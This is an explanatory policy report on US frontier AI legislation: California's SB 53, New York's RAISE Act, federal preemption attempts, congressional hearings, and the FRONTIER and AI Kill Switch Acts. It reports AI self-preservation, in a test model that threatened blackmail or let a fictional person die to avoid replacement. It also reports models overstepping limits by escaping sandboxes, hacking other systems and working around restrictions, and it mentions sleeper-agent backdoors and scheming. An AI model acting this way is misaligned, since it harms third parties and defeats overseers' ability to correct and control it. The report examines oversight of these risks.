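Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It was the first American statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum.

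The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) drops the $100 million condition and counts later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the results, protect unreleased models from theft and manage dangers from using models internally. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of the dangers from internal use.

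The law does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a framework with lax standards complies as long as it covers the listed topics. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Before 2026, no frontier statute penalized a developer for abandoning a voluntary safety promise. A developer can still change its promise, but it must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the public record of having broken its own rules would probably do it more harm.

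SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, though fewer of them than SB 1047 would have. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

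Like SB 1047, SB 53 requires disclosure, but it leaves out the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The original bill was closer to SB 1047. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to have a yearly independent audit. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

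The amendment removed the ban, the audit and the section on whistleblowers, cut the fines by 90% and copied California's definitions, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley also found that New York's law is now stricter in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, pay toward its costs and, if they are privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more.

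That office may prove to be the most important difference, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, lets it write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The same department already supervises cybersecurity at financial companies. California's law gives its agencies no comparable power, so stricter rules there would generally need another vote of the legislature.

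The table compares SB 1047 with the two laws in their final form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or a costly fine-tune of such a model | Over 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Same as SB 53 |
| Who bears the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
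| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or in some cases at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Written before training; redacted copy published | Published framework | Published framework |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
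| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and officers | Employees who manage safety risks | None in the act |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

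### One incident under the three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $150 million on computation to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and uses the model in California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its staff discover that the model has bypassed the company's controls, entered a hospital's network without being told to and switched off equipment, injuring a patient.

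Both laws in force would already have applied for some time. The company should have published its framework, published a report on the model at release, and filed its disclosure statement in New York. The event is a critical safety incident in both states because the company's loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily harm.

If other patients are still in imminent danger, both laws give the company 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to alert the police or another suitable authority. Even if the company sends that alert, New York's office must still receive a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services must receive one by March 16. Neither state requires the company to shut the model down, but if the company has promised in its framework to do so in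 such a case, it must keep that promise or face a fine.

If SB 1047 had become law, the company would have had to report to the attorney general by Thursday morning. Its safety protocol would have had to specify in advance when it would shut the model down, and it could not have kept the model in commercial use while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The penalty could have reached $15 million if the attorney general showed that a violation of the bill had caused the injury. Under either of the two laws that were enacted, the largest fine for a first failure to report is $1 million.

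If the hospital's staff had noticed in time and nobody had been hurt, SB 1047 would still have required a report, provided the episode had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, it must report only if the model deceived it to defeat its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. It is therefore doubtful that either law would require a report of an episode like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. This is the most serious gap in the two laws for anyone who wants early warning of loss of control.

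Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have the same deadlines for reporting incidents as larger ones, but the penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers.

### Auditors in California and a withdrawn bill in Utah

The two laws depend heavily on self-reporting by companies. In September 2026 California moved toward outside checks when Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

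Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors may not have a financial interest that could impair their judgment or evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher rank, the "independent verification organization," for auditors who show that they can assess AI risks. An audit can help a company that is later sued over harm from its model, because a court may treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

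That incentive is modest, and its value will depend on the quality of the audits. If the standards are weak, a company could gain some legal protection without becoming safer. Tech trade associations still opposed SB 813, while AI safety groups backed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft from June. That draft would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors, but the final law has an existing agency organize the system.

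Part of the industry had come to favour stricter rules than the law imposed. The committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a system modelled on aviation safety, with compulsory third-party tests of the largest models and power to block their release. In 2024 Anthropic had said only that a requirement of this kind would probably come and that the details needed experimentation.

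Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed them up and to consult experts on four stronger measures: placing outside verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check the companies' safety reports, creating a kill switch that the government could verify, and widening incident reporting to include loss of control. He asked for their recommendations by November 16. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, and LaCasse (2026) pointed out in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the new laws do not contain one.

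In Republican-governed Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill in 2026 much like SB 53. It would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclosed problems. Fiefia withdrew the bill but told a Washington panel in December that he plans to bring it back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Utah's legislators are also considering whether to make audits compulsory, but Fiefia warned that companies would choose and pay their own auditors.

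### Three attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The clause did not replace them with federal rules. Its backers put it in a budget reconciliation bill because senators cannot filibuster one. To satisfy the rules for such bills, Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

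The opposition crossed party lines. Forty state attorneys general objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the Senate version. The decisive defection came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted such laws and laws on children's online safety, but then abandoned the deal, arguing that the exemptions still left children and performers unprotected. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

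The Senate opposed preemption less firmly than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once his deal had collapsed, and many senators who favored a national standard had no reason to defend a clause that was going to lose. The vote is even weaker evidence of concern about frontier risk. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 before Newsom could sign it, but the senators who defeated it talked mostly about children, artists and the rights of states. Advocates of frontier safety won largely because they had allies who cared about other harms.

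Republican leaders in the House tried again that fall, hoping to add preemption to the defense authorization act, but gave up in early December. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the federal broadband program's funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

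An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can threaten lawsuits and withhold money, which may lead a state to abandon its law. New York and California did not abandon theirs. The California Governor's Office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) listed the state's law on frontier models among the protections the order threatened. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

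On March 20, 2026, the White House returned to Congress with a legislative framework that urged lawmakers to preempt state AI laws and adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard." Hochul signed the final RAISE Act a week later. The FRONTIER Act, which reached the House in July, also contained a preemption clause.

### The argument over one national rule

The industry's most general argument is that a company serving the whole country cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. On the same panel as Fiefia, he cited online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. States might also define AI products differently. He argued that large companies can pay lawyers to deal with these differences, but smaller ones may have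 to leave some states.

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. He expected about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue, because businesses would adopt AI faster. Wagener also counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

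The estimate assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI substantially, that preemption would undo that effect, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and taxable income by as much as Wagener supposed. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA chose the values for adoption and productivity itself. Even if those values are right for state AI laws as a whole, the estimate is of little use for judging the laws on frontier models, because the 131 new laws cover all sorts of uses of AI and the total does not show which ones are expensive. SB 53 makes a handful of very large developers publish safety plans and report disasters. It is hard to see why this would make a hospital or a law firm slower to buy AI software.

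The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is also weaker for frontier models than for most AI products. New York copied California's definitions, revenue threshold and requirements for the contents of a safety framework, so a developer can write one framework for both states. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. Both laws let a developer report under an equivalent federal standard if the state officially accepts it. New York's registration and fees are an extra burden, and its new office could add more, so the two states' rules may diverge. Utah's bill would have added a third set of rules, but so far the states have mostly copied one another.

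A stronger argument for federal action is that a pathogen or a rogue model would not stop at the California border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match. California's rules also bind companies whose products the whole country uses, although only Californians elect its legislature. Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. State legislators accept part of this argument. Fiefia told the panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Under that division, laws like SB 53 and his own bill would be stopgaps.

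States reply that they have had to act because Congress has not. Fiefia called them "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on. He objected to a federal proposal to block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law and let courts settle any direct conflicts case by case. Schruers said he wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

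Much of this disagreement would disappear if Congress passed a federal law at least as demanding as SB 53. States would lose little by deferring to it, and companies would have a single rule. The 2025 moratorium would have given companies uniformity without a federal law to replace the state ones, so the case for it looked weak to people worried about catastrophic risk. California has accepted the argument for uniformity within the state. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject adopted since January 2025, but it replaces them with a state law. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

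## January 2025 to August 2026: hearings, incidents and the first detailed bills in Congress

Mitt Romney's licensing bill lapsed at the start of January 2025, and for the next several months Congress argued mainly about whether to stop the states from regulating AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state laws. Loss of control had come up again six days earlier, when the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI.

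### A hearing about China

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists eight Republicans and eight Democrats. The chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by discussing chip smuggling and a "new Cold War." Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, also began with the threat from China, showing footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a film clip of people fighting an AI army that had "broken loose from human control," and said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until "we know it is safe."

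Krishnamoorthi was working on a bill about artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. The bill would require such systems to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that bind people. The blogger thezvi objected in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that nobody knows how to ensure either alignment or obedience to the law. If so, the bill would amount to a ban until researchers learned how.

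Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. By this argument, a country could win the first race and still lose the second, so members who wanted to beat China could take loss of control seriously without giving up that goal. Beall asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about limits if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

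Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which his company asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails implied that the firm would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that Anthropic had set up an extreme situation and had not seen the behavior in the real world. Krishnamoorthi then got him to confirm that in another experiment a model had let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced.

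Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research openly and increasingly with the government. Dunn asked whether a model could behave well for months and then change. Clark acknowledged that researchers can build such "sleeper agents," which act normally until they are given a trigger phrase. He said an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for this. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. His doubt was reasonable, because publishing a dangerous finding does not fix the problem.

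Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members," but asked whether attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety features to seat belts, which help sell cars. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions, but Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, thought the world was far from reaching one.

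According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own," could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time ran out before Beall could answer. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research and development.

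Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said the hearing showed a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The blogger thezvi agreed that some questions were excellent, but thought most of the hearing was spent on market share and slogans about winning. He also accused Clark of holding back what he knew about the danger. The focus on China gave Republicans and Democrats a shared reason to talk about loss of control, but it also encouraged them to think of the danger as foreign. Clark, for example, said that Americans could manage such behavior at home but not in China. The bill that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced that day would only bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Moran stayed interested and sponsored two bills on AI incidents and shutdowns a year later.

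### Compulsory testing at the Department of Energy

Three months after Beall asked for a classified testing program, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create one. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is dated September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would give the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, regardless of revenue.

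Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed on request, which could include the system's code, training data and weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training. The department's testers would attack the system's safeguards at least as hard as they expected real attackers to. They would also estimate how likely the system was to cause an "adverse AI incident," and the developer would receive a formal report. Such incidents include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming," in which a system deceives its operators about its abilities or aims. They also include serious damage to the labor market, which reflects Hawley's wider criticism of the industry.

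The bill would bar anyone from releasing an advanced system without taking part in the program and supplying the materials, with a fine of at least $1 million a day and no upper limit for violations. But a company that cooperated could release its model even if the model failed every test. The two senators' 2023 framework would have let a regulator refuse a license, whereas their 2025 bill would first collect evidence and give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

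If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department's recommendations would have to cover options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Two parts of the bill would probably cause problems. The definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," which includes a chatbot that writes a long answer when a user asks for a short one. Such a broad definition does little harm while it only guides research, but it would be unworkable as a trigger for penalties. The bill also sets no rules for protecting the model weights that companies hand over, although a government store of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had led the campaign for the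 moratorium on state laws.

### Two meetings in the spring of 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a low-key roundtable with AI executives, academics and company managers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Dave Min, shows that members meant many different things by AI risk. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about fake pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force.

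Anthropic had recently announced that only selected customers could use its Mythos model, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted serious federal funding for safety research, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. His colleague Hodan Omaar had taken a similar position at Schumer's forum in 2023.

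The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost of Florida, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. The roundtable produced no bill, and it matters as evidence mainly because Crane, a conservative Republican with no record as an AI specialist, asked about human destruction in front of colleagues. The reporter did not describe anyone mocking him.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, held a public panel on April 29 that lasted about 75 minutes and streamed live from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.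 Sanders said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes."

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Xue lamented that the international community had not dealt effectively with either existential risk or rapid job loss, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft.

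Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition," meaning that opposition to uncontrolled AI now ran from Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted that his main example was chatbots that harm young people. The coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025 was also motivated largely by concern for children, so it is uncertain how many of its members would back a law about superintelligence.

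Sanders aimed the event partly at the White House. Before Trump met Xi in May, Sanders urged the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. The panel publicized the risk of extinction but asked nothing of other senators.

### The executive branch acts without a statute

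In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the news site ArcaMax reported. He had repealed Biden's order on AI less than 18 months earlier. The new order calls for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

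On June 12 the Commerce Department took a stronger step and used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the order said.

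These measures showed that the government could take a leading model off the market in a matter of days, a power that Altman, Bengio and others had asked Congress to create in 2023. But no statute defined how much risk was too much or guaranteed companies a quick hearing. Congress also had no assured way to learn what the reviews found. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A company that wants government contracts and export permission may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

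### Models break out of a test

In the week of July 20, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate programs from other systems, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. One of the models was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not yet released, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Thirteen months earlier, Clark had reassured the House committee that dangerous behavior appeared only in extreme experiments.

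Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Lawmakers could no longer treat the problem as one company's carelessness, but the sponsors of the July bills built their public case on OpenAI's incident.

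On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would let the government stop a frontier model. The sponsors of both mentioned the break-in or had news stories about it on their websites. One such story, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), reported that Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill in light of OpenAI's admission. But the printed text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stamped July 13, the week before. Moran had also introduced a bill in late June that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov, 2026). The other July bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from early June.

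The idea for these bills came before the incident, which gave lawmakers an example they could describe in a sentence. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass in the current Congress. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office.

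### The FRONTIER Act: who it covers

On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for comments on a much larger draft, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft was 269 pages long and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors then revised the provisions on frontier models and introduced them as a separate 74-page bill.

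Obernolte and Ted Lieu led the House task force that stopped short of recommending licensing in 2024. In July 2026, each introduced a bill that would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop using a model.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on July 23, when the House received it, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Two other sources give earlier dates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by an advocacy group, puts the introduction on Tuesday, July 21. The sponsors had prepared a summary by that day, but the U.S. House of Representatives text is stamped July 22.

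The bill uses computing power to decide whether a company is a frontier developer, and spending to decide how many duties it has. Accounts also differ over which of the two determines whether a company is covered. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, stressed spending on research and development.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
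| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Also hire a government-licensed assessor |

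The revenue test for large developers is far lower than the $500 million a year in California and New York, so the federal duties could reach a company earlier in its growth. But the duties apply only to a developer that meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence but had no sales would be exempt from the framework, audit and assessor requirements.

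A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include every developer whose work poses catastrophic risk, which would be impossible if doing so took a lower threshold than the one Congress chose.

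### The FRONTIER Act: audits and assessors

Large developers would write, publish and follow a framework much like the one SB 53 requires, but federal regulations would set minimum standards for it. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish the audit report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

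An audit of this kind cannot reveal that a company has faithfully followed a bad plan. The bill's answer is the independent verification organization, or IVO, an assessor that the Under Secretary would license. It resembles the voluntary scheme that California adopted two months later, but every very large developer would have to hire one. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, including precautions for models that it used only internally. The process would work as follows:

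1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion.

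If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to issue a further report. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Because each company would choose its own IVO, an IVO might go easy on a company to keep its business. The Under Secretary would therefore have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. But the bill would shield licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. However, the shield would leave the loss of a license as the main punishment for careless work.

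The standard an IVO would apply is also weaker than it sounds. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases and double economic growth could accept a considerable chance of disaster under that test. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill leaves the first decision to release a risky model to companies with a strong incentive to release it. The text supports this objection, because a company must answer an IVO's criticisms but no section expressly requires it to follow the advice or hold back a model the IVO considers unsafe, although later regulations might.

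### The FRONTIER Act: incident reports

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill lists "loss of control of such model" without that condition, so a commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. That seems the natural reading, and it would close the most serious gap in the state laws. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company might argue it had kept control of a model it could still switch off.

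### The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Such an order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the government would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a written finding and last 90 days. Renewing the final order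 would require a new finding based on the current facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. This would let the government act quickly, but a company could lose several weeks of business because of a mistaken order.

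The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. On a literal reading, a risk that exists now would qualify even if the disaster itself were distant. A Secretary could then halt a model that might help somebody build a weapon next year. Companies would argue that Congress meant an approaching disaster, and a court would probably have to decide. The Secretary could also decline to act, even if an IVO referred a case.

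Another clause would limit the President by making Section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to strike down any other action taken for that reason. If the government relied on such a risk when it used export controls against Anthropic in June, the clause would bar it from doing so again. Officials might still get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

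### The FRONTIER Act: penalties and state laws

A company that broke the reporting or assessment rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. SB 53 has the same limit per violation, but that limit does not grow with each day the violation continues. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident and assessment reports and could sue to enforce the reporting and assessment rules.

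In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. This restriction is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Despite the word "new", the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing laws as targets of the clause, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

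Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, leaving a gap before the federal requirements applied. Companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Very large developers would have a year after the first available IVO received its license. The government could take 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. In the meantime, companies might not have to report incidents to any regulator, though they could keep reporting to states voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised the same concern about the IVOs, which it expected to take years to establish. It also criticized the bill for having no expiration date for preemption and no channel for whistleblowers.

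Neither a ban on releasing dangerous models nor a requirement to have a shutdown switch falls clearly within the three areas. Read literally, the bill would stop California from requiring the reports it now requires, but might leave it free to pass those provisions of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The sponsors probably did not intend that, and a court might read the clause more broadly.

LegiScan shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both lead sponsors sit, and to the Science Committee. The sponsors rewrote it in November.

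### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, is only 15 pages long and deals mainly with shutting models down. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models." Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the bill and said companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch," Nextgov reported.

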